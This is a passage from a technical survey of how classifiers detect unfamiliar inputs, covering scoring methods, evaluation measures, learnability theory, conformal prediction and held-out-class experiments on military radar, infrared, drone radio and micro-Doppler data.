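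OpenMax lowers a new image's raw scores according to how extreme the image's distances from the class averages are, and gives the amount it removed to "unknown". Suppose the image with scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 lies so far from the first class's average that OpenMax removes 90% of the 4. The first class keeps 0.4 and "unknown" gets 3.6. After the usual conversion, "unknown" has 89%, and the first class falls from 95% to under 4%.

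OpenMax's curve describes only familiar images, so it can estimate how rarely a T-72 looks this unusual, but not how often a bulldozer would look this much like a T-72. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods based on extreme values often perform poorly when there are many features, and that scores based on distance to a cluster or typical example struggle when unknown objects overlap with known classes. Limiting the space around a class helps only if the network places unfamiliar objects outside that space.

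### Measuring a score

Researchers compare scoring methods mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three tanks score 9, 7 and 4 and two bulldozers score 5 and 2, the tank scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

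The AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a fielded system uses one. A second measure, usually called FPR@95, is the false-acceptance rate (the share of unfamiliar inputs the system accepts) when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues measured it for 14 image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For scores based on the models' outputs, including the highest softmax probability and energy, FPR@95 averaged more than 60%.

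Both measures depend on the tester choosing objects that are unfamiliar to the model. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) got an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The "unfamiliar" class was memos, and the model had trained on memos. Removing them from the training data and retraining the model raised the AUROC to 0.911. The opposite mistake, such as testing only on objects that look nothing like a tank, is probably harder to notice because the result looks good.

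### The same threshold in a new theatre

Neither measure accounts for how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones, which is much better than the average Li and colleagues found. An army uses the system first on a training range at home, where 2% of inputs are unfamiliar, and then in a new theatre, where 30% are.

| Out of 10,000 inputs | Home range | New theatre |
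|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | 200 | 3,000 |
| Familiar inputs accepted | 9,310 | 6,650 |
| Unfamiliar inputs accepted | 40 | 600 |
| All accepted | 9,350 | 7,250 |
| Unfamiliar share of accepted inputs | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| All rejected | 650 | 2,750 |
| Unfamiliar share of rejected inputs | 25% | 87% |

Both columns have the same model, threshold, AUROC and false-acceptance rate, but an operator who sees a label in the new theatre is about 19 times as likely to be looking at an object unfamiliar to the model. To bring that probability back to 0.4%, the developers would have to cut the false-acceptance rate from 20% to about 1%.

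An "unknown" label is also more likely to be correct in the new theatre, where nearly nine out of ten rejected objects are new. On the home range, three out of four are ordinary objects that the system should have named, and operators may learn to ignore the label.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, and so no information about what share of inputs will be unfamiliar. A unit in the field can estimate that share from the rejection rate, which rises from 6.5% to 27.5% in this example. Subtracting the expected 5% from 27.5% and dividing by 0.75 (the gap between rejecting 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones) recovers the 30% share of unfamiliar inputs.

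The estimate works only if the 95% and the 20% still hold, and a new theatre may change both. Dust and new viewing angles can make ordinary T-72s look strange. If the system accepted only 80% of familiar inputs, it would reject 3,800 of 10,000 inputs. The formula would then put the unfamiliar share at 44%, when it was still 30%.

### When detection can be learned

A better score would improve the numbers in the table, so it matters whether enough training data could always produce one. In ordinary classification, if future inputs come from the same source as the training data, suitable methods approach the best rule available to them as the data grow, whatever that source is. Fang and colleagues studied the same question for unfamiliar inputs in a 2022 conference paper, which the 2024 article extends. They call detection learnable if a single training method approaches the best available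 rule for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a given collection.

"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detection is not learnable without restrictions on what the unfamiliar inputs may be. The problem is that known and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a smeared radar image could come from a T-72 or from a vehicle outside the training set. A classifier should label the image a T-72 if no new vehicles ever appear, but reject it if new vehicles produce most such images. A training set that contains only known vehicles can't settle which situation applies, so more data of the same kind will not supply the missing likelihood ratio.

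Detection can still fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of rules that have limited flexibility but can accept infinitely many inputs. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have this limited flexibility. A finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the data don't show whether a gap contains more T-72s or something else. For standard fully connected networks, they show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but the number of possible images is enormous.

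They also show that detection is sometimes learnable. With a limited number of familiar datasets, it is learnable exactly when one rule can be nearly the best for the familiar data and for every kind of unfamiliar data that might come with it. They consider this condition realistic when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

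Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory highly pessimistic, since detectors often do reasonably well on benchmarks. But their own results are more pessimistic in one respect. They disprove one of Fang's conjectures and show that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough, even under a looser definition of learning. If a gap of known size separates the two, however, a system can simply accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

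If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, developers can tell a buyer in advance how many examples they need. Otherwise the method still works with enough examples, but the number depends on facts about the data that nobody knows beforehand.

The gap is also hard to count on in war. A bus may be far from every T-72 in the training set, but a newer tank that shares much of the T-72's hull probably isn't, and decoy makers try to make the gap as small as possible.

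### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that the common scores fail for a more basic reason. A developer wants to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, but output-based scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label to choose, and distance scores measure whether the features are unusual. Li and colleagues say that better scoring formulas cannot fully correct this mismatch.

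In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Because the network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network trained only to tell a T-72 from a BMP-2, a BTR-70 and a ZSU-23-4 could likewise fail to separate a different tank from the vehicles it was trained on.

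To find the best that any distance score could do, researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real developer wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones. Even that classifier made errors. With the largest model they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, its separation of the two groups was still more than 5% short of perfect on a difficult set of photographs.

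Much of the remaining error came from features unrelated to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Picking the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse on others.

They also tested popular remedies, including training the model to be unsure about a set of outside examples, much as Flynn and colleagues do with confusers. This improved detection on most tests but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%. A military classifier trained this way might recognize more bulldozers as unfamiliar but misname more T-72s in bad weather.

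Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. One network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outsiders, but not hamsters and mice.

A third remedy is to model the familiar data directly and reject whatever is improbable under the model. Li and colleagues give a small example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate model of the familiar data is the first curve, under which −3 is very suspicious, although an unfamiliar value almost never falls there. Ranking values from low to high works better, with a calculated AUROC of 0.92 against about 0.86 for the accurate model. But choosing that ranking requires knowing that unfamiliar values are usually higher.

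Other researchers have qualified this argument more than refuted it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes its finding as complementary. Some poor results come from badly built tests, as with the memos, and a better test removes them. But after correcting for this, Balachandran found the same kind of gap across 19 settings. A probe trained on examples of the unfamiliar class could pick it out with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1, and no detector trained only on familiar data matched it. The information was usually in the network, but training on familiar data alone gave the detectors no way to locate it.

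*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 versions of one image network, each trained differently. It confirmed that many scores work less well on familiar images that the network misclassifies, as expected if they mostly measure the network's uncertainty. But two scores that use richer information from the features, NNGuide and GRAM, worked about equally well whether or not the network had labelled the familiar image correctly. This weakens the claim that all such methods detect only the classifier's uncertainty, but it doesn't address the problem in the dog experiment, where the features themselves overlapped.

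*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) proposes using features from a layer before those built only for the known classes, because nothing makes the later layers keep the information that would distinguish an unknown object. This suggests that a military developer could start with a broadly trained network and keep its general features available for rejection, even if the final layers only distinguish four types of vehicle. Li and colleagues agree that broad training usually helps, though it did not remove the problem in their tests.

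### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. It guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and the proof doesn't require the model to be accurate.

The developers set aside labelled examples that the model did not train on, say 999 of them. For each one they calculate a strangeness score, for instance 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. They take the 950th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new input, the system returns the set of labels whose strangeness scores are at or below the cut-off. A clear image might produce the set "T-72", a blurred one might produce "T-72 or BMP-2", and a very odd one might produce an empty set.

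If the new input comes from the same source as the 999 examples, its correct label's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. A poor model still reaches 95%, but its sets contain too many labels to be of much use.

The 95% is an average. A system could include the right label for 99% of T-72s and only 70% of ZSU-23-4s and still meet it, if T-72s are common enough. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each class, but they need enough examples of each.

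To reject unfamiliar inputs, developers can apply the same method to any familiarity score, such as energy or the Mahalanobis distance. They use the 999 familiar examples to choose a cut-off that accepts a new familiar input with 95% probability, which limits false rejections to 5%. The method doesn't limit false acceptances, because the proof covers only familiar inputs. In the table above, conformal prediction could guarantee the 95% but not the 20%.

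Label sets have the same limit, because no set can contain the correct label for a bulldozer when "bulldozer" isn't on the classifier's list. A system with a 95% guarantee includes the correct label for about 93% of all inputs if 2% are unfamiliar, and for about 67% if 30% are unfamiliar.

The guarantee for familiar inputs also no longer holds in the new theatre. The proof assumes that the new input and the 999 examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the examples are from German grassland and the new image is from a desert, the new image is more likely to have an unusual score, so it is no longer equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. A new class of vehicle also breaks exchangeability.

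Statisticians have a version for the desert case that gives more weight to the examples that most resemble the new conditions. It needs another likelihood ratio, between the old theatre and the new one. Developers can estimate this ratio from unlabelled images, which a unit starts collecting on its first day, but the estimate is poor if the old examples include nothing like a desert. The more dependable fix is to collect new examples in the theatre, have people label them, and calculate a new cut-off. Until a unit has done that, the 95% figure applies to the place where the developers collected their data.

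## Experiments on radar, infrared, radio and sonar data

Developers can set a false-rejection rate using only familiar examples, but they need unfamiliar objects to estimate a false-acceptance rate. Because no army has images of equipment it has never seen, researchers leave some known classes out of training, then test the finished classifier on them and count how often it outputs "unknown". Most published evidence on how target classifiers treat new objects comes from this procedure, called the held-out class test.

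### How the test works and how it can mislead

MSTAR contains radar images of ten vehicle types. Researchers might train a classifier on nine of them, leaving out the D7 bulldozer, and then test it on new images of all ten. Because they know what every image shows, they can count every false acceptance, where the classifier labels the bulldozer as one of the nine known types. An army in the field usually can't, since often nobody goes back to check whether a distant vehicle classified as a T-72 really was one.

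The result can depend on which class the researchers hide from training. A bulldozer has a blade and no turret, so a classifier of armoured vehicles can fairly easily recognise it as unfamiliar. If the researchers hide the T-62 instead, the classifier has to distinguish it from another Soviet tank that was in its training data. It helps to hide different classes in turn and report how much the results vary.

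A single accuracy figure can also hide a complete failure to reject unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a test has 1,000 images spread evenly over ten vehicle types, one of them hidden during training. A classifier that identifies the nine known types perfectly but never rejects anything scores 90%, even though it gives a known label to all 100 images of the hidden type. Results for known and hidden types therefore need separate figures.

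Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the hidden vehicles' scores are using information that no fielded system will have. Flynn and colleagues divide their vehicles into three groups. "Mission targets" are the vehicles the system should name, "in-library confusers" appear in training without their names, and "out-of-library confusers" appear only in the test. Researchers can avoid the problem by tuning the threshold on the in-library confusers and then checking it on the out-of-library ones.

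Flynn and colleagues chose the threshold that maximizes the difference between the share of confusers caught and the share of targets wrongly rejected. This rule gives equal weight to the rates of missed confusers and rejected targets. Equal weighting would not suit a munition that might kill a bulldozer driver, where missed confusers matter more, or a ship's gun that must not ignore a missile, where rejected targets matter more.

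### Radar images from MSTAR to 2025

Tests with confusers are older than deep learning. The US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the MSTAR dataset in the late 1990s as part of a programme that aimed to do more than produce a benchmark. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) describes the programme's preferred approach, in which software predicts how a vehicle would look to the radar in a given situation and adjusts the prediction as the situation changes. The paper contrasts this with matching new images against stored measurements, which works only in situations that the stored set covers. A modern network trained on measured images has much the same limitation.

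*Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) describes perhaps the first work on rejecting confusers in SAR, in which researchers built correlation filters for the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72. These filters measure how strongly a new image matches a template. Later studies extended the test to all ten MSTAR types with other classifiers. None of these studies used confusers in training. The 2016 paper's own method calculates how probable an image is under each known class and rejects the image if every value falls below a threshold. The paper tests confuser vehicles and patches of empty ground separately, which is sensible because a system that rejects trees may still accept a bulldozer.

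*Target-centered models and information-theoretic segmentation for automatic target recognition* (2003) measured performance on public radar data at different confuser-rejection thresholds, and the computation required. But the many studies on MSTAR are hard to combine because, according to the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), researchers have used so many versions of the standard and extended tests that their methods can't be compared directly. Most of them also leave out SLICY, a non-vehicle object made of simple geometric shapes that comes with MSTAR.

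Researchers using deep networks differ on whether to train the classifier on examples that stand in for unknown inputs. Oveis, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images*, adapted OpenMax without such examples and tested it on MSTAR with no prior information about the unknown vehicles. Sisti and Bennette (2022), in *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*, compared ways of obtaining outside training examples for both SAR and ordinary overhead images.

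*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) tested a classifier for seven MSTAR types on held-out MSTAR vehicles and several less similar kinds of input, including simulated SAR images with different backgrounds. The researchers removed the bulldozer and tank classes from the simulated set because they could have counted as either familiar or unfamiliar. With more labelled training images of each known type, the classifier became much better at detecting the held-out vehicles, but its detection of the other inputs hardly changed. Collecting more images of a T-72 may therefore help a system recognise that a similar vehicle is not a T-72. This is harder than detecting less similar inputs, and probably more important for an army.

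Flynn and colleagues (2025) trained mostly on simulated images and tested only on measured ones. Ten of the classes were mission targets, three were in-library confusers, and the rest appeared only in the test. Training penalized the network when a mission target produced a feature vector with a magnitude below 50, or when a confuser produced one with a magnitude above zero. The researchers trained 25 networks, differing only in their random starting values, for each of six quantities of measured training images, from 0 to 250.

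The system then averages the size of the feature list over all 25 networks to decide whether to reject an input, and averages their outputs to choose the label. Flynn and colleagues point out that a few networks with strong wrong answers can skew a plain average, especially for confusers. Their alternative is a second, small network that learns which of the 25 to rely on, though it also needs training data, which was scarce to begin with.

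### What a radar classifier may really be recognising

Classifiers reach almost 100% accuracy on MSTAR's standard test. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) attributes such scores to carefully prepared images, and *ATRNet-STAR* argues that results under MSTAR's ideal conditions cannot show that researchers have solved the recognition problem.

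Shaya measured how much the ground around a vehicle helps a network identify it. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of 128 by 128 MSTAR images, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 99.1% on complete images. Researchers have known about this problem since 2004, and Shaya claims only to have confirmed it with a modern network.

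Shaya's results on ATRNet-STAR are new. This collection covers 40 civilian vehicle types in several scenes and was designed to avoid MSTAR's link between vehicle and background. With the vehicle blanked out, the network was still right 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The position of the blank square explains little of this, because a network that saw only the position reached 5.2%. A larger model pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images relied on the ground even more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, reaching 79.2% on the MSTAR frames compared with 73.3%.

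Shaya's experiments concern naming, but they create a difficulty for every rejection test on such data. If the ground gives away a vehicle's name, then hiding a vehicle probably hides its ground as well. A detector that seems to recognise an unfamiliar vehicle may be reacting to unfamiliar grass. Suppose a detector reacts only to the ground:

| Image | Correct output | Output of a detector that reacts only to the ground |
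|---|---|---|
| Known vehicle, familiar ground | Its name | Its name |
| Known vehicle, new ground | Its name | "Unknown" |
| New vehicle, familiar ground | "Unknown" | A known name |
| New vehicle, new ground | "Unknown" | "Unknown" |

If every vehicle type has its own patch of ground, a held-out class test covers only the top and bottom rows, where the useless detector is always right. It leaves out the two middle rows, where that detector would fail. Researchers could also blank out the vehicles and recalculate the rejection score. If the score still separates held-out types from known ones, the separation comes from the ground.

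### Infrared and satellite images

Scherreik and Rigling (2015), in *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images*, ran held-out class tests on images from forward-looking infrared cameras, which helicopters and aircraft use to see heat. They grouped vehicles into wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks, then held out one or more groups. One of their methods draws two parallel boundaries instead of one and rejects inputs beyond the far boundary. Another uses the data to find a good probability threshold. They reported separately how well each method distinguished the known classes and how well its threshold worked, which not all later studies do.

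Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) describe *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* as, to their knowledge, the first work on the problem for target recognition, although Scherreik and Rigling's work and the radar studies with confusers came earlier. They add a yes-or-no classifier for each known category to an existing recognition network, and report in their abstract that this beat many other methods on a US Army infrared collection. Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, applied the same idea to satellite photographs of ships and found that it identified unknown images better than OpenMax.

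Warner and Patel conclude that an operator can now know whether to believe a classification. Their test does not establish this, because a classifier can mislabel a familiar image.

### SCOUR on US Army infrared data

*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) uses the same Army collection as Safaei and colleagues. The collection contains eleven classes: the 2S3, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR, BTR-70, D-20, MT-LB, T-72 and ZSU-23, plus a pickup and an SUV. The images come from a mid-wave infrared camera, and Cuellar and colleagues shrank each vehicle's image to 32 by 32 pixels.

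SCOUR combines two networks. One is an ordinary classifier that produces percentages. The other, called the detector, is trained on the same images to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The detector's outputs need not add up to 100%, so an unfamiliar vehicle can get low values for every class. Neither network is trained on unfamiliar vehicles.

The developers then run a set of familiar images through the detector. For each class, they calculate the detector's average output and the standard deviation, which is the typical distance from that average. When a new image arrives, the system calculates how many standard deviations the detector's output for each class lies above or below the average. It multiplies each result by the classifier's percentage for the same class. If the largest product is at least the threshold T, the system outputs that product's class. Otherwise,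 it outputs "unknown".

In an example with invented numbers, the classifier labels an image of a BMP-2 correctly with 90% confidence, and the detector's BMP-2 output is 1.2 standard deviations above average, so the product is 1.08. The classifier also labels a pickup as a BMP-2 with 90% confidence, but the detector's BMP-2 output is 4 standard deviations below average, so the product is −3.6. The pickup's largest product is about 0, because the other classes have tiny percentages and their products are near 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the BMP-2 is accepted and the pickup is rejected.

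Under this formula, a BMP-2 whose detector output is exactly average gets a combined score of 0 however sure the classifier is, and the same threshold would reject it. The combined score is therefore not a probability, so users have to find a good value of T from test data rather than by deciding how certain the system should be.

Cuellar and colleagues ran three tests. In the first, which mixed tracked and wheeled vehicles, they trained the networks on seven types and used the pickup, the SUV, the T-72 and the ZSU-23 as unknowns. They then trained on the five tracked vehicles, with the six in the wheeled group, including the D-20 towed howitzer, as unknowns. In the third test, they swapped the two groups.

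The experiments compared SCOUR with three existing methods. Class anchor clustering (CAC) trains a network to gather each class around a fixed point. ARPL + CS learns what does not belong to each class and generates confusing artificial images. "Good Classifier" is a carefully trained ordinary classifier that rejects an input when the highest percentage it assigns to any class is low. AUROC measures how well a method separates known from unknown vehicles, and accuracy covers only the known vehicles.

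| Known vehicles | Measure | SCOUR | CAC | Good Classifier | ARPL + CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mixed types | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Seven mixed types | Accuracy | 82.9% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.6% |
| Tracked | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Tracked | Accuracy | 78.7% | 76.1% | 78.3% | 27.8% |
| Wheeled | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Wheeled | Accuracy | 69.9% | 79.6% | 75.9% | 55.1% |

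SCOUR separated known from unknown vehicles better than the other methods in all three tests. In the wheeled test, though, it correctly identified known vehicles less often than Good Classifier, and almost ten percentage points less often than CAC. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that SCOUR rejects unknowns without compromising the recognition of known classes.

The paper doesn't explain the loss. SCOUR doesn't change how the main classifier is trained, so the detector cannot directly make it less accurate. But the final label is the class with the largest product, so the detector can change which class is chosen. The classifier may also have learned the wheeled vehicles less well than CAC's network did.

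Some of the baselines were weak. ARPL + CS named only 27.8% of the tracked vehicles correctly, when guessing among five classes would give 20%. That looks more like a failure in training than a fair measure of the method, so beating it is little evidence that SCOUR works well. Good Classifier is a better comparison, and SCOUR beat it by 0.87 to 0.80 in the wheeled test. Cuellar and colleagues did not compare SCOUR with the module from Safaei and colleagues, even though both groups used the Army data.

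SCOUR was also tested on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, with six animals as known classes and four kinds of vehicle as unknowns. For all three rival methods, the printed accuracy and AUROC have the same digits, such as 78.13% and 0.7813. These two measures would rarely match so exactly, so one column is probably a copying error. The Army results do not have this problem.

Cuellar and colleagues repeated the mixed test with a different network design, ResNet-18. Accuracy rose slightly, from 82.9% to 83.8%, but AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.82. Vaze and colleagues had earlier found, on ordinary images, that better classifiers also tend to be better at rejecting unknowns. One comparison between two networks isn't enough to overturn that finding, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a more accurate upgrade will also be better at rejection.

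The tracked test was the hardest for SCOUR. Wheels and tracks may be hard to tell apart at 32 by 32 pixels, where they may take up only a few rows of the image. All three tests held out types of vehicle, not distances, seasons or times of day, so they do not show how SCOUR would treat a familiar BMP-2 on a hot afternoon if its training images came from cold nights.

### Drones and their radio signals

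Recognising drones by radio differs from recognising vehicles in images, because the classifier listens to the link between the drone and its pilot.

*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* tested Open-RFNet on recordings of 24 types of drones and flight controllers, plus one class of background signal. The researchers trained on 20 classes and held out the other five, which included a DJI Phantom 3, while the related Phantom 4 Pro stayed among the known classes. They used a second network to generate artificial signals and took the ones the classifier got wrong as examples of an extra "unknown" class. They then applied a version of OpenMax.

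With a noise-removal step, Open-RFNet correctly named 95.1% of known signals and flagged 96.1% of unknown ones. Without that step, it still named 94.6% of the known signals but flagged only 65.0% of the unknown ones. None of the other network designs tested flagged more than 66.1% of the unknown signals in the noisy recordings. A unit that monitored only the known drones would have seen accuracy fall by half a percentage point and would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong, while the system accepted about a third of the new drones as familiar types.

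The recording conditions were also favourable. Fifteen drone types hovered indoors, 5 metres from the receiver. The others flew outdoors at near, medium and far distances, but the researchers used only the near recordings because some of the more distant signals were very weak or absent. Military operators would want to identify a drone long before it came that close.

Rejection methods did not transfer easily between networks either. When the researchers fitted the rejection part of a rival system, UIOS, to Open-RFNet's network, it failed to recognise unknown drones, although the complete UIOS system had done almost as well as Open-RFNet. A supplier's figure for a rejection method therefore applies to the network on which the supplier tested it. Another rival, S3R, caught nearly all the unknown drones but correctly identified only 90.9% of the known signals, and fewer than 80% for three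 of the known types.

The results also depend on the share of unknown drones chosen for the test. In Open-RFNet's test, five of the 25 classes were unknown, so about one signal in five was unfamiliar, and 84% of the signals the system flagged were unknown. At a base where only 2% of signals were unfamiliar, with the same error rates, only about 29% of flagged signals would be unknown.

In *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026) studied retraining as well as the rejection of unfamiliar signals. They trained their system on 18 drone types and withheld six. The system rejects a signal if its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest known type is more than three standard deviations above that type's average. If the distances followed a bell curve, this rule would accept about 99.7% of familiar signals. The researchers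 acknowledge that this assumption needs more checking in complicated radio environments. They report that the system rejected the unknown drones, but they tested only one split between known and unknown types.

The system then sorts the rejected signals into groups, each of which should correspond to a new type of drone. The groups' purity, the share of signals that belonged to the most common type in their group, was 92%. But two drone types were each split across two groups, one apparently because hovering, recording and navigating produce different signals, and the other probably because the radio environment changed. An analyst who relied on the groups could report two new types of enemy drone when there was only one.

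Liu and colleagues also tested adding the new drone types to the classifier. When they retrained the network only on the new types, its accuracy on the 18 original types fell to 0%. Keeping five stored examples of each original type restored it to 100%, while accuracy on the new types stayed at about 98%. This supports keeping old images when retraining a mine classifier, though a network may forget less, or need more stored examples, when the data are more varied.

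### Drones and their radar echoes

Radar can also identify a drone from its rotors. The spinning blades shift the frequency of the echo in a pattern, known as micro-Doppler, that depends on the number of rotors and blades and on how fast they turn. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, studied a receiver that sends no signal and picks up echoes of the signals from 5G phone masts. They simulated the echoes of five types of drone and a bird, then left one, two or three of the drone types out of the training data.

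The researchers trained the classifier on extra artificial echoes that obey the physics of rotors. With two drones withheld from training, the method grouped the unknown echoes by type almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what random grouping would give. The score fell to 0.01 when the artificial echoes came from an ordinary generator, which was given only the name of each class.

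But the system has to notice that an echo is unfamiliar before it can put it in a group, and it was bad at that. In a comparison with different numbers of hidden drones, the AUROC values were:

| Hidden drones | Ordinary generator | Physics-based generator |
|---|---|---|
| Racing drone | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Racing drone, Matrice 600 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Racing drone, Matrice 600, fixed-wing drone | 0.30 | 0.56 |

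Guessing would give 0.5. A value of 0.25 means that the system scored the racing drone as more familiar than a known target in about three out of four pairs. It would therefore tend to reject known drones before the new one.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan argue that the mixed AUROC results reflect tighter boundaries around the known classes, and that grouping is the measure that matters. This argument is weak because AUROC covers every possible threshold, so making a boundary tighter or looser shouldn't change it much. They also tested the same two hidden drones in a separate experiment, where the ordinary generator got 0.46 and the physics-based one 0.56. In the table, the ordinary generator got 0.63 and the physics-based one 0.49. Differences of this size between two experiments suggest that neither generator reliably detects unknown drones. The grouping result may still be useful to a unit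 that has another way of noticing new drones.

All of these echoes came from a simulator with six classes. Real echoes would include effects that the simulator leaves out, and a real inventory would include many drones whose rotors turn at similar rates. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan found that overlapping rotor rates already reduced the grouping score to 0.54 when they hid three drones.

### When the conditions change too

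In most of these tests, the objects withheld from training were recorded with the same sensor as the known ones, and often at the same site and in the same season. In war, a new vehicle is likely to appear in a new place, where familiar vehicles also look different. Researchers have usually studied new objects and new conditions separately. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, for example, trained on radar images taken at 17 degrees and tested on images taken at 30, but its tests with unfamiliar inputs used a classifier for the standard conditions. Flynn and colleagues came closer to changing both together by moving from simulated to measured images.

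In Shaya's tests on ATRNet-STAR, a network trained on scenes of sandstone and bare soil named 96.8% of vehicles correctly in those scenes, but only 22.8% of the same kinds of vehicle among factories, city streets and woods. The background was misleading, as accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8% when the network saw only the vehicle. When it saw only the background, accuracy was 75.6% in the training scenes and 6.9% in the new ones. A larger model pretrained on SAR images reached only 16.8% on complete images from the new scenes.

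These vehicles were all known types, so the right response was to name them. In the new scenes, a rejection rule could mark most of them "unknown", which would be safe but give the operator very little information. It could also accept most of them and show the operator wrong names for about three in four. A held-out class test in the original scenes cannot show which would happen.

The angle of the radar has a similar effect. Shaya gave every network the same amount of training data and varied the angles from which it came. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy, because it took images away from the most useful angle. A developer with a fixed budget for radar flights would do best to prioritize the angles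 closest to those the system will meet in use.

Shaya's most worrying result concerns incomplete reference libraries. An army can easily photograph its own vehicles from every angle, but it may have images of a new enemy tank from only one or two. Shaya simulated this by giving most vehicle types training images at the test angle and leaving a few types without any. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network correctly named the types without these images 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. It misidentified most of these vehicles as types that the library covered well.

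Adding images of well-known vehicles made the network worse at recognising the rest, probably because it learned to associate the look of a steep image with the types it had seen from that angle. This could also make rejection harder, because an image of the new tank may share more features with well-covered vehicles at the same angle than with the tank's own training images. Shaya's proposed check on the angle gap for each candidate vehicle might miss the problem, since the well-covered vehicle that the network predicts would have no gap.

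Sonar would need the same kind of combined test, because a sonar image of a mine also shows its surroundings, such as sand ripples or weed. If researchers withhold one type of mine from training but take all their images from one stretch of seabed, they could find that their detector works well there without learning whether it would work elsewhere. To prepare a vehicle for the Red Sea with data from Hawaii, they would have to withhold a type of mine and a type of seabed together, then check that the vehicle doesn't reject every familiar mine on the new seabed. The test would also need to include known rocks and drums, because mine hunters have to investigate whatever the classifier cannot identify, and a classifier that marks every odd rock "unknown" would slow them down.

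Deliberate interference by an opponent is harder to represent in experiments. The results on noisy drone recordings suggest that interference can impair the rejection of unfamiliar objects long before it impairs the naming of known ones, but jamming, unlike ordinary noise, is aimed at a particular receiver. The hidden classes are also ordinary vehicles and drones rather than decoys, so the false-acceptance rate could be much higher for decoys than for a hidden truck or tank.

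## Experiments on text classifiers and general-purpose AI models

Researchers can hold out classes of text as easily as classes of vehicle, and text is much cheaper to collect than radar images. But the usual public collections consist of news headlines, reviews and online posts, which don't closely resemble patrol reports or intercepted messages.

### How unfamiliar text reaches a document sorter

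Suppose an army uses software to sort incoming reports into four subjects: supply, maintenance, medical and enemy activity. The software splits each report into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then works like the four-vehicle model.

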